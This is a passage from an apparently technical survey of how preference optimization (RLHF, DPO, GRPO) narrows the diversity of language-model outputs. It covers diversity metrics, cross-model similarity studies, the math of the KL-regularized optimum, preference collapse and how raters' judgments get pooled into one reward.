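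Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) take the argument about errors further in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, where they argue that variety is only worth counting among answers that are good enough to use. For each of 108 open-ended programming tasks, they drew 32 programs from each model and ran them on test inputs. A program was valid if it always returned a result without an error, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. Their simplest score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

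On a related score based on pairs of programs, models with preference optimization did better than SFT models, and both did better than base models. The same ranking held for 100 story prompts, where a language model judged the stories' quality and similarity. This is the strongest evidence against a simple collapse in diversity, but it is easy to overstate. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues as showing that preference-tuned models have more diversity *among* high-quality outputs, but for code, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among valid programs than SFT models did.

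A hypothetical example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a programmer samples 32 programs from an SFT model, and 12 work, of which 9 are distinct. After preference optimization, 28 of 32 work, of which 14 are distinct. The programmer now has 14 different usable programs instead of 9, although the share of duplicates among working programs has doubled from 25% to 50%. Someone who samples only once is more likely to get a working program, but that program is also more likely to match another user's.

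The result for stories is less certain than the one for code because a single model judged both quality and similarity. The score multiplies quality by variety, so a large gain in quality can outweigh a loss of variety. On variety alone, preference-tuned models' stories scored lower than those of SFT models. The combined score can't determine whether the trade is worthwhile, since that depends on what the reader wants.

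### Why varied wording can hide repeated ideas

Two sentences can express the same idea with almost no words in common. "Time is a river that carries us along" and "the hours slip downstream like water" use the same image, but they look nearly unrelated in a count of distinct word sequences. A model that paraphrases well can therefore score high on surface diversity (variety in wording) and low on semantic diversity (variety in meaning).

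Training made the Olmo 3 Think model's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. On story prompts, its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have suggested that the model's variety had more than tripled. Across all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to about 1.8 in the final models.

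Embeddings are a better guide to diversity than word counts, but wording affects them too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested this on correct solutions to math problems. They asked people with engineering backgrounds whether two solutions used the same approach, for example whether both were algebraic or one was geometric. They compared these labels with standard diversity measures and found two ways the measures go wrong.

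One difficulty is that most solutions to a problem restate the question, define the same symbols and format the answer alike. Correct solutions to the median problem shared 61% of their words, and the measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems with more overlap than that. The measures are also sensitive to rewording. When the researchers changed only local wording or notation, such as writing *y = mx + b* as *mx − y + b = 0*, solutions with the same approach ended up farther apart than solutions with different approaches. This happened with embeddings as well as with word counts.

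To avoid both problems, Lee and colleagues had a language model sort the solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels in 85% of cases, about as often as two people agreed with each other. On average, 16 correct solutions from a small base model covered 2.3 approaches, compared with 1.8 after the model was trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For a somewhat larger model, the figure fell from 2.0 to 1.8. These losses are smaller than embedding distances often suggest.

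Olmo 3's 62% loss during its first SFT is a drop in embedding distance, which doesn't mean it produced 62% fewer ideas. Some of the drop may come from a shared tone or layout. Embedding distance can also fail to reflect repetition that a careful reader would notice, so the figure could overstate or understate the loss of ideas.

### Similar answers within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how alike finished models are, rather than comparing each model with its own earlier versions. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100, and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail.

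In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

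Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models. If every model had its own style and ideas, all 50 would have come from one. Someone who asks a second chatbot for a fresh idea may therefore get much the same idea the first one gave. The studies of single shops and streaming services have no direct counterpart to this.

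Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed much of this evidence and found it weaker than it looked. Their main objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to different requests, which is around 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts this point and calls the comparison a reference for scale only.

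For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence relative to this baseline. But the average similarity *between* models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the same as the median for pairs with different ideas.

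Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. They had a language model label the image in 2,150 metaphors from the original project, written by a partly different set of models. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, with many rarer images making up the rest. This corrects the two-group description, and in one sense it makes the outputs look even more concentrated. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

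Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. A thousand human writers might also overuse the river as a metaphor for time, since it is one of the oldest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Until someone collects answers that people wrote themselves, the evidence shows that models are alike, but not that they are more alike than the people whose writing they might replace.

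For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and collected another 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better, as expected for requests with no single right answer. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models that scored each answer by the probability they assigned to it.

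Reward model scores matched human ratings less well when people rated the answers as similar in quality, and also when raters disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model gives different scores to answers people like equally, and that training then favors one of them without good reason. Even a small difference in scores can have a large effect if the model is strongly optimized for reward.

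Part of this result would appear with any imperfect scorer. Removing the clearly good and clearly bad answers leaves only small differences in quality, so scoring errors matter more and the correlation drops. An average of people's ratings is also a noisier target when they disagree. The finding fits the worry about arbitrary winners but doesn't establish it, since Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on these scores and check whether its answers became less varied.

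### Compared with web search, and over three years

For factual questions, the realistic alternative to an assistant is a web search. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 models against a web search baseline on 155 topics, including historical events and important figures from 12 countries.

The researchers gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, split the answers into single factual claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Grouping avoids most of the trouble with paraphrases, because two wordings of one fact count once. They then computed an effective number of distinct claims from the groups, using the exponential of the entropy, much as the Vendi score does. A model that keeps producing new claims needs more samples to reveal them, so the researchers cut every sample to the point where it covered an equal share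 of the claims its source would eventually produce.

Every model produced a less varied set of claims than the first 40 web pages from a Google search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was too incomplete for a full comparison. Giving models access to search results increased the variety of their claims, and larger models tended to produce less variety than smaller ones. But those 40 pages have many authors, and few people read them all. Someone who reads only the top two results might see fewer distinct claims than a good chatbot answer contains.

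Wright and colleagues also found that diversity rose over three years of releases, in most model sizes and in every family except Qwen. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found a decline in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured how much answers differed between providers' models in each of nine successive release periods.

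On the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each provider, and the distance fell every time.

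The steep decline was measured on only ten objects. Patel and colleagues also turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding, so lists that grew more alike in length or layout would seem to contain more similar ideas. The small decline on everyday requests comes from a wider range of prompts and is perhaps the safer estimate.

The two trends are compatible. Wright and colleagues measured how many different facts a single model gives across many requests, while Patel and colleagues measured how far models from different companies differ on the same creative request. Each model's output could become more varied even as the models become more alike. Neither trend can be attributed to preference optimization, because newer models also differ in their pretraining data, their size and how much of their training text other models wrote.

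## Why optimizing a reward concentrates probability on a few answers

Preference optimization could narrow a model's answers in two ways. The policy that best satisfies the training objective might itself be narrow, in which case better training would only reach it sooner. Or that policy might be varied, but training might fail to reach it. For RLHF, we can check the first possibility mathematically because the objective has an exact solution.

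### The optimum of the RLHF objective

RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the sum over all possible answers *y* is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define another policy, π\*, by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and dividing by the total *Z*, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

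$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If one puts that expression in place of *r* in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest only at π = π\*. Dymetman (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The result is older, and Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* as belief updating, in which the reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(*r*/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior.

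For any two answers A and B, *Z* drops out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, no matter how strong the optimization is. If they differ, the ratio of the higher-reward answer's probability to the other's grows exponentially as β shrinks.

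### What happens to a 60% majority

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the raters' odds of 60 to 40 equal exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The formula for the ratio then becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

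At β = 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time, the same as the raters' share. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives A 98.3% of the time. The table shows how often it gives A for three different reference policies.

| β | Reference 50:50 | Reference 60:40 for A | Reference 40:60 against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
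| 0.5 | 69.2% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

A large β keeps the distribution of answers close to the reference policy's, while a small β concentrates it on the answer most raters prefer. In the last column, moderate optimization makes the answers *more* varied, moving them from 60:40 to an even split, because the raters prefer the reference policy's less common answer. Optimizing a reward therefore doesn't always reduce variety, but enough optimization will if one answer scores higher than all others.

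Even a narrower majority can concentrate probability on one answer if β is small enough. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and the reference model gives each equal probability, the optimized model gives A 59.9% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98.2% at β = 0.01. The effect depends on the reward gap divided by β, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Comparing values of β from different papers therefore requires knowing how each team scaled its rewards.

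Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, so the effect on any one answer is smaller. Suppose there are 100 equally likely answers and one scores 0.405 above the rest. At β = 0.1, its share rises from 1% to 37%, and the effective number of answers falls from 100 to about 35. But raters seldom favor one exact text. If they favor a kind of answer, such as metaphors that compare time to a river, the probability of every wording of it is multiplied by the same factor, and the kind as a whole behaves like answer A in the table.

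### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the view that a model should give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. In their example, a restaurant chain asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu, and it matters a good deal whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

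Xiao and colleagues first prove that without a penalty, the optimal policy gives only the answer with the highest reward, so an answer preferred by 51% of raters is given 100% of the time. They also object to the results with a KL penalty, shown in the table above. Even at β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' 60% only if the reference policy gives both answers equally often. A reference that leans 60:40 towards A raises the figure to 69.2%, and one that leans 60:40 the other way lowers it to 50%. This happens even though the reward model in the example is perfect. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same broad family does not remove the bias, and they propose a different regularizer that would match the raters' shares.

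The extreme case is called preference collapse. If the reference policy gives one of two answers essentially all the time, so does the trained policy, whatever the raters prefer. This follows from the formula, but it is a limiting case and tells us little about references that are merely skewed. Suppose the reference gives answer B 99% of the time and answer A 1% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer A. The trained policy then gives A 1.5% of the time at β = 1, 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. At β = 1, the penalty is so strong that the policy rarely gives the answer most raters prefer. At β = 0.05, it gives that answer almost always, even though 40% of raters prefer B. The term "preference collapse" can cover both failures, and changing β to fix one makes the other worse.

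To see whether the extreme case occurs in practice, Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference policy gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which makes longer texts far less probable.

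If length is the cause, though, the finding is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it appears. A particular long answer recommending tea may be a billion times less likely than a short one recommending coffee, but there are far more ways to write a long answer, so 50% of all answers could still recommend tea. To show that minority opinions disappear, a study would have to group the answers by opinion and add up the probabilities in each group.

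### When the optimum itself is narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call a policy multimodal if it gives all high-reward answers high probability. They use the formula for the ratio to work out when the optimal policy is multimodal, and conclude that with common settings it often is not, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training.

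One cause is that small differences in reward become large differences in probability when regularization is weak. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a regularization strength of β = 0.001 as common. With that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy is *e*¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely to produce the higher-scoring answer.

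In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a correct answer typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Because correct answers all earn the same reward, their probabilities keep the ratios they had in the reference policy, so a valid but unusual solution stays unusual. Making β smaller doesn't help, because β only affects the ratio between answers with different rewards.

When the rarer of two answers earns the higher reward, β determines which is more likely after optimization. In one of the paper's simulations, one good answer had a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, and another had a reference probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132. In the trained policy, the second answer did overtake the first between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.05, the formula predicts that the second answer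 is 22 times as likely as the first.

The word "collapse" fits the first of these cases much better than the second, in which correct answers earn equal rewards. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Dymetman shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the base model with its incorrect answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. If a base model gives three correct answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time, the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. Strong optimization in this case removes only the mistakes, which may disappoint a developer who wants unusual solutions to become common.

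GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the same formula. It picks one good answer *z* as an anchor and gives every answer *y* whose reward exceeds a threshold the new reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers that the reference model rarely gives receive a bonus just large enough to cancel their disadvantage, so at the optimum every good answer has the same probability as the anchor.

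The paper's experiment closest to ordinary preference optimization tests MARA on open-ended questions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a trained reward model. It also shows how much diversity a standard method loses.

| Model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity | Reward from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| Standard training (GRPO) | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
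| MARA, standard KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

MARA improved the reward, but its effect on variety is less clear. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose by 0.2 to 0.7, with standard errors of about 0.25, and embedding diversity did not improve over standard training. Surprisingly, standard training barely changed the number of distinct kinds and lowered embedding diversity by only 12%. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and developers usually stop well before that.

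### Whether nonzero probability is enough

A KL penalty is also the standard defense against collapse. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward alone makes a language model produce only its few highest-scoring texts, and that the penalty avoids this by making the target a full probability distribution. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use a similar argument to rule out collapse in their training method, since a penalized optimum gives every possible action some probability.

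The factor exp(*r*/β) is never zero, so any answer the reference could give remains possible. But a person who asks a question once sees only one answer, which is unlikely to be a rare one. In the worked example at β = 0.1, answer B appears about once in 59 answers, although 40% of raters preferred it. At β = 0.01, it appears less than once in 10¹⁷. In practice, sampling could not distinguish that policy from one that never gives B.

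So the penalty rules out complete collapse, but the optimum can still come close to it. The argument by Korbak and colleagues works best when β is about as large as the differences in reward, because the policy then keeps much of the reference's variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as only counteracting the pressure towards collapse and needing careful tuning. It proposes removing the pressure itself by dividing each reward by the answer's probability.

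Some experiments support the idea that penalty strength matters. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts the individual first, and rewarded only one side in each run. The weaker the penalty and the longer the training, the more the model favored the rewarded side by default, including on topics it had not trained on. With only two permitted answers, they could compute the RLHF objective exactly instead of estimating it from samples, so sampling noise cannot explain the shift. However, in most runs all the preference labels favored the same side. Those runs show that a one-sided reward produces one-sided answers, which is less surprising than a 60% majority turning into 98%.

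Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries less varied. This is harder to reconcile with the formula, since a large enough β should restore the SFT model's variety. Their runs were probably some distance from the optimum, so the training procedure is also worth examining.

### When the training procedure is to blame

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training can miss the optimum. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for writing 1 or 2. At the optimum, the model would write the two numbers in the same ratio as before training. Yet across several values of β and random seeds, all but one run ended with the model writing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored, so apparently some settled on 2. The objective cannot explain any runs that settled on 2, because the optimal ratio of 1 to 2 is the same in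 every run and favors 1.

In its ICLR abstract, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". That is right when rewards are unequal and β is small, but when rewards are equal, the algorithm seems to cause much of the collapse.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) can concentrate probability on a few answers. GRPO is a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They study it with rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty. Every policy that gives only correct answers then gets the maximum reward, whether it gives one solution or a hundred, so the objective doesn't favor keeping any variety.

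The sampling then decides. Suppose a model knows two correct solutions, and by luck the first appears more often in a group of samples. Each appearance adds to that solution's score, so the first one gains more and will probably appear more often in the next group too. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

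where η is the step size, *A*⁺ is the credit that each correct answer gets and *K* is the number of samples. The larger the lead, the faster it grows. In the end the weaker solution becomes so rare that the samples miss it altogether. With 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups, and at 0.1% it appears in fewer than 2%. Training can't reinforce an answer it never sees.

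In a simulation with three correct outputs, the one with an early lead ended up with nearly all the probability. When all outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still settled on one of them, and chance determined which. Early luck plays a similar role in Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product model. A KL penalty should pull the policy back towards the reference, but Lochab and colleagues left it out on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did in the last stage of its training.

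Dymetman identifies another problem that remains even with a penalty. A language model cannot represent every distribution over texts, so it may only be able to approximate the filtered model. In his toy example, one policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers just as the base model does. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With his numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, because a small gain in correctness then outweighs a large loss of variety. The best policy available to the model can therefore be narrow even when the ideal one is not. Dymetman argues that this is usually the case in practice, but he illustrates it only with small constructed examples.

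Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence explains the loss of diversity. Maximizing the RLHF objective means minimizing KL(π‖π\*), the reverse KL between the policy π and its target π\*. The reverse KL penalizes a policy heavily for giving answers that the target rarely gives, and much less for leaving out some that the target often gives. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame this asymmetry and recommend approximating the forward KL, which penalizes omissions. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, in effect, that direction matters only if the policy is too inflexible to match its target. Minimizing either KL can make a flexible policy match its target exactly, so if the target itself is narrow, changing the direction will not restore variety.

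Both positions can be right about different cases. For a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, the target gives the weaker answer almost no probability, so changing the direction of the divergence wouldn't bring it back. For equal rewards, the target is fine and the approximation may well matter. Li and colleagues' method found better solutions to hard optimization problems, reaching 43.9% on their quality measure against 40.1% for GRPO. That is some evidence that exploration lasted longer, but it doesn't show that the direction of the divergence was the cause, partly because their method minimizes a squared error.

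The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Computing the KL divergence over all possible texts is infeasible, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared common ways of doing so. Adding the simplest estimate to the reward, as in InstructGPT, pushes the policy in the right direction on average. Adding the same estimate directly to the training loss produces a push that averages exactly zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect however large β is. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss, and its push is biased. A reported β of 0.1 therefore does not guarantee that training was heading for the optimum with β = 0.1. The study measured accuracy and stability, not diversity, so it remains unclear how much these errors reduce variety.

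### How DPO moves probability

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF on paper but approaches it through pairs of answers. For a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, let *m* be β(log ρ(*y*_w) − log ρ(*y*_l)), the quantity inside the logistic function in DPO's formula. Differentiating the training loss, −log σ(*m*), gives an update in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

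The factor σ(−*m*) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, so the gradient on both answers shrinks as the model learns the correct order.

When each pair of answers in the data has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The pressure to widen this ratio weakens as the ratio grows but never reaches zero, so no finite ratio minimizes the loss. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner but does not set a limit. Only conflicting judgments do that, either about the same pair or about similar pairs from which the model generalizes.

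The loss also depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, not on their total. Suppose A and B each start at 10%, with the other 80% spread over answers that no rater has compared. If 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when A is about 58 times as likely as B. The model can reach that ratio by raising A to 19.7% and lowering B to 0.34%, or by lowering A to 5% and B to 0.087%. The loss is the same either way, but the second option raises the uncompared answers from 80% to about 95%, even though no one has judged them to be good.

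*DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO and reports that both the preferred and the rejected answers became much less likely, on test data as well as training data. One likely reason is that the two answers in a pair often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one.

The preferred answer can become less probable even as the loss steadily improves, an effect *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers, such as paraphrases of the preferred one. The paper calls it catastrophic if the probability shifts to much worse answers, which can even mean the opposite of the preferred one. The catastrophic form occurred even in training on a single prompt with one-word answers, so it does not require a messy data set.

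Displacement can raise or lower variety, depending on where the freed probability goes. If the model scaled up every answer it had not been trained to avoid by the same factor, most of the freed probability would go to answers that were already common. If the probability moved to many different texts, variety could increase. DPO narrowed the outputs of Olmo 3's Instruct line overall, but the figures do not show how much of the narrowing came from displacement and how much from the reward gaps that DPO is supposed to reproduce.

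### Compared with a recommender's cutoff

A recommender's top-*k* list also turns a small gap in scores into a large gap in exposure. With two items and one slot, the higher-scoring item gets all of the exposure, however small its lead. If a reference model gives two answers, A and B, equal probability, the optimized policy gives A probability σ(*d*/β), where *d* is A's lead over B in reward. This probability rises smoothly with *d* and is 50% at *d* = 0. As β shrinks, the curve approaches the recommender's step, so a one-slot list behaves like a policy in the limit of very strong optimization.

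For larger β, a ranked list and a policy respond differently to gaps in score. At the list's cutoff, a lead of 0.001 decides which item is shown, but it has no noticeable effect on a policy with β = 1. A list with six slots shows the first and sixth items to every visitor even if their scores are far apart, while a policy that gives one answer at a time shifts probability toward the higher-scoring answer whenever two scores differ, even among its best answers.

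Personalization matters more than the shape of the curve. Suppose 60% of users want A and 40% want B, and compare four systems that each show one item or answer at a time. In the table, the personalized list matches each user's taste perfectly, and both policies start from a reference that gives A and B equal probability.

| System | A's share of exposure | Users who get what they prefer |
|---|---|---|
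| Personalized list | 60% | 100% |
| Bestseller list | 100% | 60% |
| Policy at β = 1 | 60% | 52% |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 59.7% |

The personalized list applies a hard threshold for every user and still spreads exposure 60:40, because users differ in which item they rank first. A standard reward model gives everyone the same scores, so its policy can spread exposure only by randomizing its answers. At β = 1 the policy matches the population's tastes exactly, but it satisfies fewer people than the nearly collapsed policy because it often gives people the answer they didn't want. Matching the raters' shares is therefore a poor goal for someone who reads a single answer and has a firm preference. It is more useful to someone who asks repeatedly and wants to see alternatives, which the personalized list in this example would never provide.

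These figures assume that the 40% who chose B actually prefer it. If everyone instead slightly prefers A but judges carelessly, a policy that almost always gives A serves its users well. A reward model trained only on pooled judgments cannot distinguish these cases, because both produce the same reward gap of 0.405.

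## How majority taste and familiarity enter the reward

Optimization amplifies differences that are already in the reward, so it matters how a gap like 0.405 gets there. Developers fit the reward to people's judgments, which can give common answers an advantage before anyone trains a policy. Fitting one score to raters who disagree tends to favor whatever suits most of them. Raters may also all prefer familiar text, which would favor common answers even if there were no disagreement.

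### One score for raters who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's judgments. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. For a set of *n* answers, one can write the count as

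$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

which is the average share of raters who prefer *a* to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, C, B and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. C gets 0.5 and B gets 0.4. B scores lowest even though it is the favorite of 40% of raters and C is nobody's favorite. If a reference model that gives all three answers equally often is optimized at β = 0.1 using Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these judgments, the resulting model gives B 0.4% of the time.

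Pooling doesn't always favor the majority, though. If the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A, most raters prefer A to either alternative. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head comparison. Without C, A would win. An answer's score therefore depends on what raters compare it with, usually other answers from the same model.

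Comparisons also don't measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. If the information makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and twenty points more useful to the other 20%, the average user gains 3.2 points, but the answer loses 80% of its comparisons with answers that leave the information out.

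A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from such comparisons will in some cases fail to rank answers by their average usefulness, even with unlimited data. They also show that pooling gives the right ranking if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer, as they might if raters were merely careless. The ranking can be wrong when the deviations depend on the answer, as they do when groups want different things.

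Hidden context can also come from the instructions labelers receive. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some labels reflect which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. Developers can treat a low figure as a sign that something missing from the data is causing disagreement, though it doesn't identify what is missing.

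### How large a minority has to be

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices. The paper used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied the size of the groups.

| Ratio of the two groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
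| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Most of the drop comes between the first two rows, so even a group making up a third of the raters was too small for the model to predict its choices. The raters were simulated and had assigned tastes, and the tastes of real groups probably overlap more.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. The smaller a group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's, the further the pooled policy must fall short of the best policy for that group. This is less surprising than the name suggests, since no single policy can be best for two groups that want different things.

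In their experiment with GPT-2, a small early language model, the more positive movie review won in 80% of the preference data and the shorter one won in the other 20%. This experiment is more informative because a review can be both positive and short. Training on the pooled reward still produced reviews that were positive and long.

Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, groups raters by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly trains the policy on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. With GPT-2, this produced reviews that were both positive and short. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained policy beat the starting model 60% of the time by the second group's standards. With pooled training, the figure was 52% when the groups were equal in size and 45% when the first group was ten times larger. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure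 could easily be off by several points.

Sorting raters into groups by their choices is a coarse version of what collaborative filtering does for every customer. Developers need a record of who made each judgment and have to decide how many groups to look for.

### Whether raters prefer familiar text

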